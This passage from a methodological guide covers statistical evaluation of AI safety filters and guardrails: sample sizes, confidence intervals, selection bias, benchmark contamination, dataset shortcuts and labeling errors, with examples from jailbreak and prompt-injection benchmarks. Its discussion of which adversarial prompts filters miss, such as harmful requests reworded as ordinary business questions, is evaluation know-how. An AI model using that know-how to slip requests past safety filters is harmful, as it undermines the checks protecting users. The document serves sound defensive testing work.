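where z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing and 1.28 for a 90% chance. If the invented filter really catches 95% and the team wants to show at least 90%, the formula gives 184 harmful prompts for an 80% chance. With its 60 prompts, the team could allow only one miss, and the filter would pass 19% of the time. The three misses it actually had support a claim of "at least 87%".

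The team has to choose both the number of prompts and the number of misses allowed before it starts. If it instead tests 59 prompts and, after seeing one miss, adds 34 more to try to qualify under the second row of the table, a filter that catches only 95% has a 7.5% overall chance of passing instead of 5%.

### What each number of examples can establish

The table below gives the strongest claims that tests of different sizes can support with one-sided 95% confidence. It also gives the two-sided Wilson interval for a filter that catches 90% of harmful prompts.

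| Examples in the class | Catch rate, if no misses | Catch rate, if 90% caught | False-alarm rate, if no false alarms | Out of reach even with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 74% | 60% to 98% | At most 26% | Catch rate of 80%, false-alarm rate of 20% |
| 30 | At least 90% | 74% to 97% | At most 9.5% | Catch rate of 95%, false-alarm rate of 5% |
| 100 | At least 97% | 83% to 94% | At most 3.0% | Catch rate of 98%, false-alarm rate of 1% |
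| 300 | At least 99% | 86% to 93% | At most 1.0% | Catch rate of 99.5%, false-alarm rate of 0.5% |
| 1,000 | At least 99.7% | 88% to 92% | At most 0.3% | Catch rate of 99.9%, false-alarm rate of 0.1% |

A hundred harmful prompts are nearly enough to say something useful about the catch rate, but the same number of harmless prompts can't show much about whether the false alarm rate is as low as most products need. All of these figures apply only if the prompts are unrelated to one another.

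The numbers also apply to each claim separately. If the team's 60 harmful prompts cover six kinds of harm, with ten of each, a perfect score on the weapons prompts shows only that the filter catches at least 74% of such prompts. A team that wants to report a catch rate for every category needs enough prompts in the smallest one.

### Splitting the labels between harmful and harmless prompts

In a pass-fail test, the maximum allowed error rates largely determine how to split the examples between harmful and harmless prompts. The minimum number for each class is about three divided by its allowed error rate. Showing that a filter misses at most 5% of harmful prompts and falsely flags at most 0.1% of harmless ones therefore takes at least about 60 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts, or 50 harmless prompts for each harmful one. If the allowed rate is 5% for both kinds of error, both classes need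 the same number of examples.

The filter must also pass the tests for both rates. If it has an 80% chance of passing each, it has only a 64% chance of passing both, so a team that wants about an 80% chance overall should plan for a 90% chance on each.

When the aim is to estimate a rate p, the number of examples needed for an interval of a given width is proportional to p(1 − p). At the invented filter's rates, equal widths would take about twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. The team did the reverse, labeling 60 harmful and 120 harmless prompts, which gave half-widths of 6.0 and 3.1 points. With the numbers swapped, the half-widths would have been about 4.1 points for harmful prompts and 4.8 for harmless ones. But equal widths are seldom the right goal, because the false-alarm rate applies to nearly all of a product's traffic, and one point can mean 100 wrongly flagged messages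 in every 10,000.

In practice, the supply of harmful examples often determines how many to label. A team that can't find more than 60 should use them all and spend the rest of its budget on harmless prompts.

### Why random traffic yields few harmful examples

A team could label a random sample of real traffic instead of choosing how many harmful and harmless messages to include. Buderer (1996), in *Statistical Methodology*, showed how to calculate the sample size this requires in medicine, where researchers often recruit patients before they know who is ill. Her method divides the number of ill patients needed by the prevalence, and the number of healthy patients needed by one minus the prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity matter equally, the study needs the larger of the two totals.

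Prevalence usually has the largest effect on the required sample size. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of a respiratory infection test, assumed a prevalence of 10%, a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and a margin of 5 points. Under these assumptions, estimating sensitivity requires 1,383 participants, while estimating specificity requires only 82. Some infections were rarer than 10%, so the researchers planned to add archived and artificially prepared samples.

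Holtman, Berger and colleagues give a more extreme example in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*. Inflammatory bowel disease affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor with chronic gut complaints, so a study of 6,146 children would contain about 61 cases. If the test found 49 of them, the interval for its sensitivity would still run from 70% to 90%. Harmful messages can be even rarer. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a team would have to label about 290,000 random messages to find the 145 it needs for an interval of plus or minus 5 points.

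A team can save labels by using what Holtman and colleagues call a two-phase design. The team runs the filter on all the traffic, labels everything it flags and a random sample of the rest, and weights the results to represent the whole. This works poorly for a filter with a high catch rate, because its few misses are scattered among a very large number of unflagged messages. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and the filter flags about 3,000 messages, including 95 of the harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 from the roughly 97,000 unflagged messages would include one of the five misses only about one time in twenty. Most samples would give an estimated catch rate of 100%. A sample with one miss would give an estimate of 49%, because that miss counts as 97 after weighting.

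Most teams instead collect harmful examples separately, from public benchmarks, hired attackers or language models. This gives them enough examples, but the examples may not resemble real traffic.

### How medical researchers plan in practice

Buderer's method has been available in medicine since 1996, but most researchers haven't used it. *Sample sizes of studies on diagnostic accuracy* (Bachmann, Puhan and colleagues, 2006) examined 43 studies published in eight leading journals in 2002. Only two reported a sample-size calculation made in advance. The median study had 49 patients with the condition and 76 without it, and both groups were smaller than those in the invented filter test. Twenty studies also reported results for subgroups of patients, typically four, but none had a sample size planned for subgroup analysis.

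Later reviews found little improvement. *Sample size and precision of estimates in studies of depression screening* covers 106 studies published between 2018 and 2021, of which 12 described a viable sample size calculation. Of the 103 studies with a usable interval for sensitivity, 58 had an interval at least 21 points wide, and only seven had an interval of 10 points or less. A safety team that borrows medicine's standards should therefore follow its written methods rather than copy the typical study.

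### What a small test is good for

A team with only 20 harmful examples may reasonably argue that a small test is better than none. Kaur defends a version of this view against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, and shows that the value of a clean result depends on which error rates are being compared. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, this result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it multiplies those odds by only 1.3. The same arithmetic applies to a filter's errors.

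Small tests are much better at rejecting bad filters than at approving good ones. Suppose a team requires a filter to catch 90% of harmful prompts. A filter that catches exactly 90% would miss four or more of ten prompts only 1.3% of the time, so four misses are good grounds for rejection. A filter that catches half would have an 83% chance of missing at least four. If the team tested 30 prompts and rejected any filter that missed seven or more, it would have about an 84% chance of rejecting one that catches 70%.

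False alarms can settle a question even faster. The invented filter's 3 false alarms in 120 harmless prompts practically rule out a true rate of 0.1%, although a filter with a rate of 1% would produce at least that many 12% of the time. Even a single error helps the filter's developers, because they can read the prompt and look for others like it.

People can misread a test result by treating a failure to find problems as a pass, or a failure to prove quality as proof that the filter is bad. Korevaar and colleagues warn of the second mistake, since a study may miss its target only because it was too small. *CG-Probes* (2026), a paper on probes that grade the urgency of patients' search queries at a Czech cancer centre, avoids the first. It uses expert grades for 90 real queries and concludes that its probes are competitive with other systems on urgency, but not that they are equivalent. Its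 analysis of emergencies uses 28 real queries, nine of which clinicians labeled as a check. A perfect score on all 28 would support a catch rate of at least about 90%, while one on nine would support only 72%.

A team can also run a small test before a large one. It labels ten to thirty harmful prompts, drops the filters that fail badly, and uses the remaining labels to test the others. If the small test can only reject filters, it doesn't make a bad filter more likely to pass the large test, provided the team keeps the size and error limit it set for the large test.

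## Choosing the examples, and the biases that more examples do not cure

A confidence interval applies only to prompts of the kind the team sampled. If users send different kinds of prompts, adding labels narrows the interval around the wrong catch rate. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the harmful prompts in a public benchmark but 90% of those that users actually send. After 57 catches in 60 benchmark prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%, which includes the 90% rate for users' prompts. After 5,700 catches in 6,000, the interval runs from 94.4% to 95.5% and no longer includes that rate.

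With p for the filter's rate on the benchmark and n for the number of prompts, the average squared error of the observed rate is

(p − real rate)² + p(1 − p) / n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In this example the typical error, the square root of the sum, is 5.7 percentage points with 60 prompts and 5.0 with 6,000. The first term comes from selection bias, a systematic difference between the test examples and the cases the claim is about. A team can't calculate it from the test results, but it can often work out whether a given choice of examples raises or lowers the score.

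### Blatant harm against plain innocence

The easiest test set to assemble combines blatantly harmful requests with everyday questions. Such a set tends to understate both error rates because it leaves out the subtly harmful requests a filter is likely to miss and the innocent requests that sound alarming, which it is likely to flag.

Suppose the invented filter catches 99% of blatant requests and 75% of subtle ones. If the team's 60 harmful prompts were 50 blatant and 10 subtle ones, the filter would catch about 57, which matches the team's result. But if three quarters of the harmful prompts in real traffic are subtle, its true catch rate on that traffic is 81%, well below the team's interval.

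Medical researchers call this a case-control or "two-gate" design, because sick and healthy participants enter the study from two separate populations. A UCSF course chapter, *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, warns that such studies tend to have an unrealistic range of patients. In a conference abstract collected in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Hyde and colleagues write that researchers should generally use the design only for the first evaluation of a test. They had to use it themselves to study hearing screening at school entry, because the condition was so rare. Safety teams usually have the same problem, because the content their filters are meant to catch is also rare.

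Two large reviews of medical studies, from 1999 and 2006, measured how much such flaws change the results. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, they compared diagnostic odds ratios. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. For the invented test, it is (57/3) / (3/117), or 741. The reviewers divided the average ratio in studies with a given flaw by the average in studies without it, so a result above 1 means the flaw makes tests look better.

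The 1999 review covered 218 test evaluations. Studies that compared sick patients with a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 4.5. The 2006 review covered 487 studies and found odds ratios 4.9 times as high in those that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Only five studies had that design, so the interval is wide, from 0.6 to 37.3, and doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction.

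If the factor of 3.0 applied to the invented test, its true odds ratio would be 247. With the false-alarm rate held at 2.5%, the catch rate would be 86% instead of 95%. A factor of 4.9 would lower it to about 80%. Nobody has shown that the medical factors apply to safety filters, so these figures only indicate how large an error a convenient test set could cause.

Even in medicine, the effect doesn't always appear. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of AI systems that detect dying bone in the hip, found the opposite pattern. Sensitivity was 89% in eight studies with healthy controls and 95% in four whose controls had other diseases, although the studies also differed in other ways. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change in accuracy after dropping four studies with separate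 control groups. The range of cases matters more for some tests than for others. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) therefore advises caution in comparing tests evaluated in different populations.

### Too few borderline harmless prompts

Some harmless prompts share their topic or vocabulary with harmful ones. A programmer may ask how to kill a process, and a nurse may ask what dose of a drug is fatal. Filters tend to make many of their false alarms on such borderline prompts, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many of them the test contains. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 20% of borderline ones. If b is the borderline share, the overall false-alarm rate is

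0.5% × (1 − b) + 20% × b

| Borderline share of harmless prompts | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 120 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 2% | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 10.3% | 12.3 |

The invented filter's 3 false alarms in 120 would be typical if about 12 of the prompts were borderline. If 2% of real harmless traffic is borderline, the filter's real false-alarm rate is 0.9%. A test with no borderline prompts would understate that rate by almost half, and a test in which half the prompts are borderline would overstate it more than tenfold. A larger test with the same mix of prompts would have the same bias. With 60 false alarms in 12,000 ordinary prompts, the Wilson interval would run from 0.39% to 0.64% and exclude the real rate.

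In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a filter that flags replies from an AI agent that closely resemble text the agent has retrieved, since copying can spread malicious instructions from one agent to the next. The test used 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, with 48 replies for each of four tasks. The filter flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgments, but when the user had asked for a word-for-word quotation, it flagged 37 of 48 replies from one model and all 48 from the other. The overall false-alarm rates were 36% and 51%, but these depend on Xiao's decision to give each task a quarter of the test, and would have been zero if the test had consisted only of acknowledgments.

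### Letting a filter choose the test prompts

Teams often collect harmful examples from the logs of an older filter, because it has already picked them out of the traffic. Suppose the older filter catches 80% of harmful messages. A new filter catches 98% of those and 60% of the rest, so its true catch rate is about 90%. If the team builds the test from the older filter's flags, the new filter scores 98%. If the team instead uses messages that the older filter missed and users later reported, the new filter scores about 60%.

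Other ways of sorting prompts have similar effects. Dropping every prompt on which several models disagree will usually remove the hard ones and raise the scores, while dropping prompts that some model handles easily will lower the scores, especially that model's. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters and picked out 291 prompts that at least seven misjudged, but used them only to study the errors. If these prompts were made into a benchmark, the ten filters' average accuracy could not exceed 30%, and an eleventh filter that played no part in the selection would probably look better than it deserved.

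In a comparable case from medicine, the 2006 review found that studies which chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had diagnostic odds ratios about half as high as studies which chose patients by their symptoms. The reviewers suspect that doctors often treat obvious cases without the test and never refer unlikely ones, which leaves the difficult cases in between.

A team can avoid this bias by finalizing the list of prompts before it runs any filter. Xiao did this for the malicious texts in the experiment. Xiao also included every legitimate reply when measuring false alarms, whether or not the model had completed its task.

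### Test prompts that the filter has seen in training

If a filter's training data includes some of the test prompts, which researchers call contamination, the filter may have memorized their labels. Contamination usually raises that filter's score without changing the others', so it can also change which filter scores highest.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two general-purpose language models, notes that searches for matching text miss copies that have been paraphrased or translated. The developers therefore also compared texts by meaning and used a judge to decide whether each close match was contamination. They removed only 0.09% of the data from the last stage of training, but the removed samples matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks they checked.

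In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe one of the more thorough audits of a safety filter, in this case a small language model that judges Russian and English text. After training it, they searched about 737,000 training texts for matches with the test prompts and found substantial overlap in four benchmarks. They then removed overlapping prompts and scored the filter again.

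| Benchmark | Overlap found | Score on the full set | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-2.0, prompts | 21.3% | F1 of 0.823 | 0.823 without exact copies; 0.809 under the strictest rule |
| S-Eval, attacks | 10.0% | Catch rate of 80.6% | 78.4% |
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | Catch rate of 99.9% | Change of less than 0.1 point |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 of about 0.51 | Change of about 0.017 |

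The changes are small, so the copies did little to raise the averages. But this doesn't show how the filter would have scored if it had never trained on them, because training on a prompt can also help the filter classify similar prompts from the same source, and those remain in the test. As Oblakov and colleagues say of the Russian prompt injections, a stable score after the copies are removed doesn't make 99.9% an independent estimate.

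The new scores have other limitations. In S-Eval, all the overlap was in one category of attack, on which the filter scored 99.6%, so removing the whole category took out contaminated prompts but also made the test harder. The search for overlap compared words only within one language, so it could miss translated prompts. It found an overlap of 0.07% for an English set of prompt injections, although that set contains the same items as the Russian one, in translation. The developers also rescored only their own filter, so the comparison with 34 others still uses the original test sets.

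A test set can become less independent even if none of its prompts enter the training data. If developers score many versions of a filter on one test set and keep the best version, they partly select for luck on that set. The same happens when they choose a threshold after seeing the test results. Oblakov and colleagues therefore held out 156 dialogues during development and used them once, on the finished filter.

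On these new, reserved dialogues, the filter wrongly flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies, or 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on two sets that had guided development. Most of the difference may come from the material, because the harmless replies continue role-plays that began as jailbreak attempts and are therefore unusual borderline cases. The new material wasn't harder in every respect, since the filter missed 9% of harmful requests in the reserved set, compared with 11% and 21% in the development sets. The developers therefore describe the reserved set as a stress test, not as a measurement of the bias from reusing a test set.

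### Recognizing the source instead of the harm

Many public collections of prompts are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and each has its own style. A filter trained on a collection of office emails labeled harmless and a collection of jailbreaks labeled harmful can get nearly every label right by learning what an email looks like. Testing on examples set aside from the same collections doesn't expose this shortcut, because it works just as well on them.

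Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how far such a test can overstate a filter's performance. Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The first method was ordinary cross-validation, which splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. The second was leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests on each dataset after training on the other 17.

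With probes on the model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when the tested dataset was left out of training. A probe therefore ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of random pairs in the first case and 8.8% in the second. On three other models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Fomin compared accuracy directly for the six datasets that had official test sets.

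| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and the official deepset test has only 116 prompts, so its gap of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. Chance cannot plausibly explain the four large gaps.

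The cause of these gaps is less clear. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a shortcut was available. But when Fomin removed 14 internal features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, the AUC moved by only 0.1 point. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. None of seven standard remedies closed it. Leaving out a dataset may also remove the only examples of some kind of attack, in which case part of the gap comes from testing on an unfamiliar kind of attack. The AUC calculation could also contribute, because it pools scores from separately trained probes whose scales may differ.

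David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later repeated the leave-one-out procedure on 13 benchmarks. They compared the malicious prompts in each benchmark with the same pool of harmless prompts, so every malicious dataset has its own AUC even if it contains no harmless prompts. Adding a short instruction after the user's text to classify the prompt raised the average AUC by up to about four points. They present this as better ranking of unfamiliar prompts and do not claim to have removed the gap.

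Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of shortcuts in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on further prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was mostly above 95%. They then had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so that a request for instructions to build a weapon became a request for a recipe. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When the language model reworded the same harmless content in a different form, most of the false alarms disappeared.

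The probes caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from other datasets. This drop is much larger than the one Fomin found, probably because each probe learned from a single collection of harmful prompts, whereas Fomin's probes learned from many. A filter with varied training data should therefore show a smaller drop, though there may still be one.

An evaluator usually can't retrain a finished filter with one dataset left out, but can choose test data from sources the developers didn't use. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) shows how much the choice matters for one filter, LR-GUARD. Its developers trained it separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives the F1 scores.

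| Training data | Tested on Aegis-2.0 | Tested on WildGuard | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuard | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version scores highest on its own source, 6 to 13 points above the next best. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because the datasets define harm differently and each version learned one definition. But a developer who published only the score from the matching test would give too favorable a figure to users whose data comes from any other source.

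### A fall from 91% to 34%, and what might explain it

Young's study is a good test of how to tell these biases apart. Of its 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were written by Young for the study. The filter with the best overall result, Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the filter may have overfitted to public benchmarks or seen them in training, but says the results can't prove contamination.

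These percentages are accuracies, and the two sets have different shares of harmless prompts. By the study's category counts, the public set has about 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 and 10. (A separate table of sources lists 100 more harmless prompts than the stated total.) A filter that never flagged anything would therefore drop from 38% accuracy on the public set to 7% on the new one.

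Approximate catch rates can be calculated from the published accuracies. Young doesn't report how each filter did on the ten new harmless prompts, so the last column gives a range that covers every possibility from none right to all ten right.

| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Catch rate, public | Catch rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29% to 36% |
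| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19% to 27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46% to 53% |

LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its catch rate barely changed. It caught few harmful prompts in either set, and its accuracy fell because it could no longer gain as much from passing harmless ones. Granite-Guardian, which Young singles out for generalizing best, caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains very little of Qwen3Guard's decline. Its catch rate fell by more than 50 points, and even at the favorable end of the range, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the new prompts is only 45%.

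Either contamination or harder prompts could produce such a fall. Young wrote the new prompts to sound like ordinary business or research questions, and acknowledges a possible bias toward styles expected to succeed. Some of the misses may also be due to the labels. The published examples of prompts outside the harmless group include two that many policies would allow, a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family.

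Results on the other public prompts are also evidence against contamination as a simple explanation. The ten filters missed an average of about 45% of the harmful prompts in two public jailbreak collections, so being public doesn't make a prompt easy to catch. To separate the explanations, an evaluator could write new prompts that match the public ones in topic, style and difficulty. If a filter did much worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, contamination would become the more likely cause.

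The new set also gives little information about particular kinds of harm, because six of its harmful categories have only ten prompts each. If a filter caught three of the ten prompts in a category, the interval for its catch rate there would run from 11% to 60%.

### Drawing a defensible set

Attackers adapt to the filter, so no fixed set of prompts, however large or well chosen, gives a lower bound on the catch rate against them. A team can still draw a set that supports a claim about a specified population of prompts. The following procedure addresses each of the biases above.

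1. Write the claim first. It should name the product, the users, the languages, the kinds of harm and whether the filter sees prompts, answers or both.
2. Take the ordinary harmless prompts at random from real traffic, or use every message from a fixed period. Reviewers shouldn't pick examples they happen to remember. If the product has no traffic yet, use a similar product's and say so.
3. Collect borderline harmless prompts separately, and choose topics that match the harmful ones. Oblakov and colleagues, for example, pair prompts about drugs with prompts about pharmacology.
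4. List the kinds of harm and the possible sources, decide how many prompts to take from each, and draw them at random. Include subtle requests, and use at least two or three sources so that one collection's style doesn't decide the result.
5. Fix the list before running any filter on it. If reviewers later remove a prompt because it is unreadable or a duplicate, they should record the reason without looking at any filter's verdict.
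6. Ask the developers what data they trained on, and search it for copies, paraphrases and translations. If they won't say, write some of the test prompts after the filter's release and report the results on those separately.
7. Look for shortcuts. Train a simple word-counting classifier on part of the set and test it on the rest. If it separates harmful from harmless almost as well as the filter does, the set doesn't show that the filter recognizes harm.
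8. Put a random part of the set aside for one final test, and report the catch rate for each source as well as the total.

With only 60 harmful prompts, the rates for individual sources will be rough. If the team took 20 prompts from each of three sources and the filter's three misses all came from one source, its catch rate there would be 85%, with a Wilson interval from 64% to 95%. That interval is too wide to establish a difference from the other two sources, but the team would know where to look for more examples.

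The team also has to weight the two groups of harmless prompts by their shares of harmless traffic. Suppose the 120 harmless prompts consist of 80 ordinary and 40 borderline ones, and all three false alarms are on borderline prompts. The raw false-alarm rate is 2.5%. If a random sample of traffic shows that only 2% of harmless messages are borderline, the weighted estimate is 0.98 × 0% + 0.02 × 7.5%, or 0.15%.

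Weighting corrects the mix of prompts but adds no evidence. By the rule of three, if the filter raises no false alarms on 80 ordinary prompts, its false-alarm rate on such prompts could still be almost 4%, and they make up 98% of the traffic. The team should label more ordinary prompts next if it wants a better estimate of the overall false-alarm rate, and more borderline ones if it wants to know which innocent users the filter will block.

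## Labeling the examples and allowing for wrong labels

Someone has to decide which of the team's 180 prompts are harmful. The confidence intervals are calculated as if all of these decisions were right, but a few wrong ones can change an error rate more than random sampling does.

### Who decides what is harmful

Labeling starts with a written policy that states what the filter should flag. Specialists, crowd workers or a language model then apply the policy to each example. A language model used this way is usually called a judge, and it can label thousands of examples cheaply. Some projects combine judges with people. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three language models labeled conversations from nine older datasets. The researchers accepted the 20,133 labels on which all three agreed and sent the other conversations to human annotators. This saves work, but no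 person sees the cases where all three models make the same mistake.

People often disagree about whether a prompt is harmful, because policies differ and a short prompt rarely reveals its purpose. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard filter, and matched the original labels for only 72.5% of them. The label changed from safe to harmful for 15.2% of the prompts and from harmful to safe for 12.3%. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the researchers counted "uncertain" answers as yes or no. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open filter, lists benchmark prompts labeled harmful that the filter's developers consider safe, including "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination".

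### What a wrong label does to each rate

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts labeled harmless, but 10 of them are harmful. The filter rightly flags those 10 and wrongly flags one of the other 990. Its actual false-alarm rate is 0.1%, but the measured rate is 11 in 1,000, or 1.1%. Suppose the test also has 100 correctly labeled harmful prompts, and the filter catches 95 of them.

| | Measured | True |
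|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 11 of 1,000, or 1.1% | 1 of 990, or 0.1% |
| Catch rate | 95 of 100, or 95% | 105 of 110, or 95.5% |
| Precision | 95 of 106, or 89.6% | 105 of 106, or 99.1% |

The same ten errors barely affect the catch rate but multiply the false-alarm rate by eleven. If e is the share of "harmless" prompts that are really harmful, the measured false-alarm rate is

(1 − e) × true false-alarm rate + e × catch rate on the mislabeled prompts

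When the true rate is close to zero, most of the measured rate comes from the second term. This term also makes bad filters look better, since a filter that missed all ten harmful prompts would have a measured false-alarm rate of only 0.1%.

Harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful lower the measured catch rate. If three of the team's 60 prompts labeled harmful are really harmless, a perfect filter would catch only 57, the same score as the invented filter.

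### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often defend their labels by reporting how well two labelers agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a judge each mark 60 of the 180 prompts as harmful, and they agree on 166 prompts, or 92.2%. Two labelers who each picked 60 prompts at random would agree on about 55.6%, so kappa is 0.825. On a widely used scale, this counts as "almost perfect" agreement.

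If the expert is right, seven of the judge's 60 "harmful" prompts are harmless and seven of its 120 "harmless" ones are harmful. A filter that truly catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless ones would then appear to catch 84% and wrongly flag 7.9% when scored against the judge's labels. This assumes the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. It reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the condition. For other comparisons, it recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". Similarly, a team that scores its filter against a judge could report agreement with the judge instead of a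 catch rate.

High agreement is also a poor safeguard when researchers use a judge to compare two systems. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which the systems were equally good but the judge was biased, and counted how often a standard test found a difference anyway. The test should find one 5% of the time, but with yes-or-no labels and a kappa of 0.81, it could find one about 37% of the time. For ratings on a scale, the problem was worst when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures. This may be because a small, consistent bias is easier to detect when the judge has little random noise, so it shows up in the test as a real difference between the systems.

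Arawjo also demonstrates the problem with 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models served as judges, and he averaged their scores. Compared with trained raters' scores on 30 essays per topic, these averages had a weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). On a five-point scale, the judges had scored one topic about 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low. A judge that is slightly harsher on one kind of attack, or on one model's style of answer, could create a false difference between two safety filters in the same way.

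### How often jailbreak judges are wrong

To test a filter that checks a model's replies, each reply must be labeled as harmful or not, and jailbreak researchers usually leave that decision to an automatic evaluator. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these evaluators with human labels on two datasets, of 400 and 330 question-and-answer pairs. The evaluators define a successful jailbreak differently. JailbreakRadar accepts any relevant answer that gives some of the requested information or expresses willingness to give it, whereas StrongReject scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

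| Evaluator | Accuracy, 400 pairs | Accuracy, 330 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongReject | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| JailbreakBench | Not the best guide; F1 of 81.2% | 85.5% |

JADES, which splits each harmful question into smaller ones and scores the answer to each, did best on both datasets. The first dataset came from the team that proposed JADES, but the second came from the developers of a rival evaluator. Mu used the same model for every evaluator that needs a general-purpose language model, so the results compare the methods rather than the products as released.

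The accuracies make the evaluators look better than they are. Only 73 of the 330 pairs in the second set were successful attacks, so an evaluator that always answered "failed" would be 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench evaluator's precision on that set was 64.7%, so more than a third of the attacks it reported as successful had failed according to the human labels.

JADES labeled only 3.9% of the failed attacks in the second set as successful, and its published scores imply that it recognized about 92% of the successful ones. But if 1% of attacks on a well-defended system succeeded, an evaluator with those error rates would report a success rate of 4.8%. The human labels are imperfect too. In the first set, three annotators labeled each pair and the majority label was used. Their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa.

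### When the labeler resembles the filter

Labeling errors that are unrelated to the filter's errors usually make the filter look worse, but errors that the labels and the filter share make it look better, because the filter's mistake counts as a correct answer.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a numerical example that also applies to safety filters. Suppose the labeler recognizes only half of all harmful prompts but never mislabels a harmless one, and the filter catches 80% of harmful prompts. If their errors are independent, the measured catch rate is still 80%. If the correlation between their verdicts on harmful prompts is 0.4, the measured catch rate rises to 96%, because the labeler tends to miss the same hard prompts as the filter, and prompts labeled harmless don't count as misses.

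Such correlation is likely if the labels come from the filter itself, from another version of the same model, or from the "teacher" model whose verdicts the filter learned to imitate. *Protect* (2025) used a teacher model to relabel publicly available safety data for training, and people checked samples of its changes. This is a reasonable way to make training data, but a test labeled by the same teacher would mainly measure how well the filter had copied the teacher.

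A subtler kind of circularity arises when developers recheck only the filter's apparent errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a review of 1,420 such errors, which the developers judged using the same written policy they had used to generate training data. They attributed 731 of the errors (51.5%) to wrong benchmark labels. After correction, the smaller filter's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. The developers call these figures conservative because they had not reviewed every error. But they had not reviewed the filter's apparent successes either, and wrong labels there could hide real errors.

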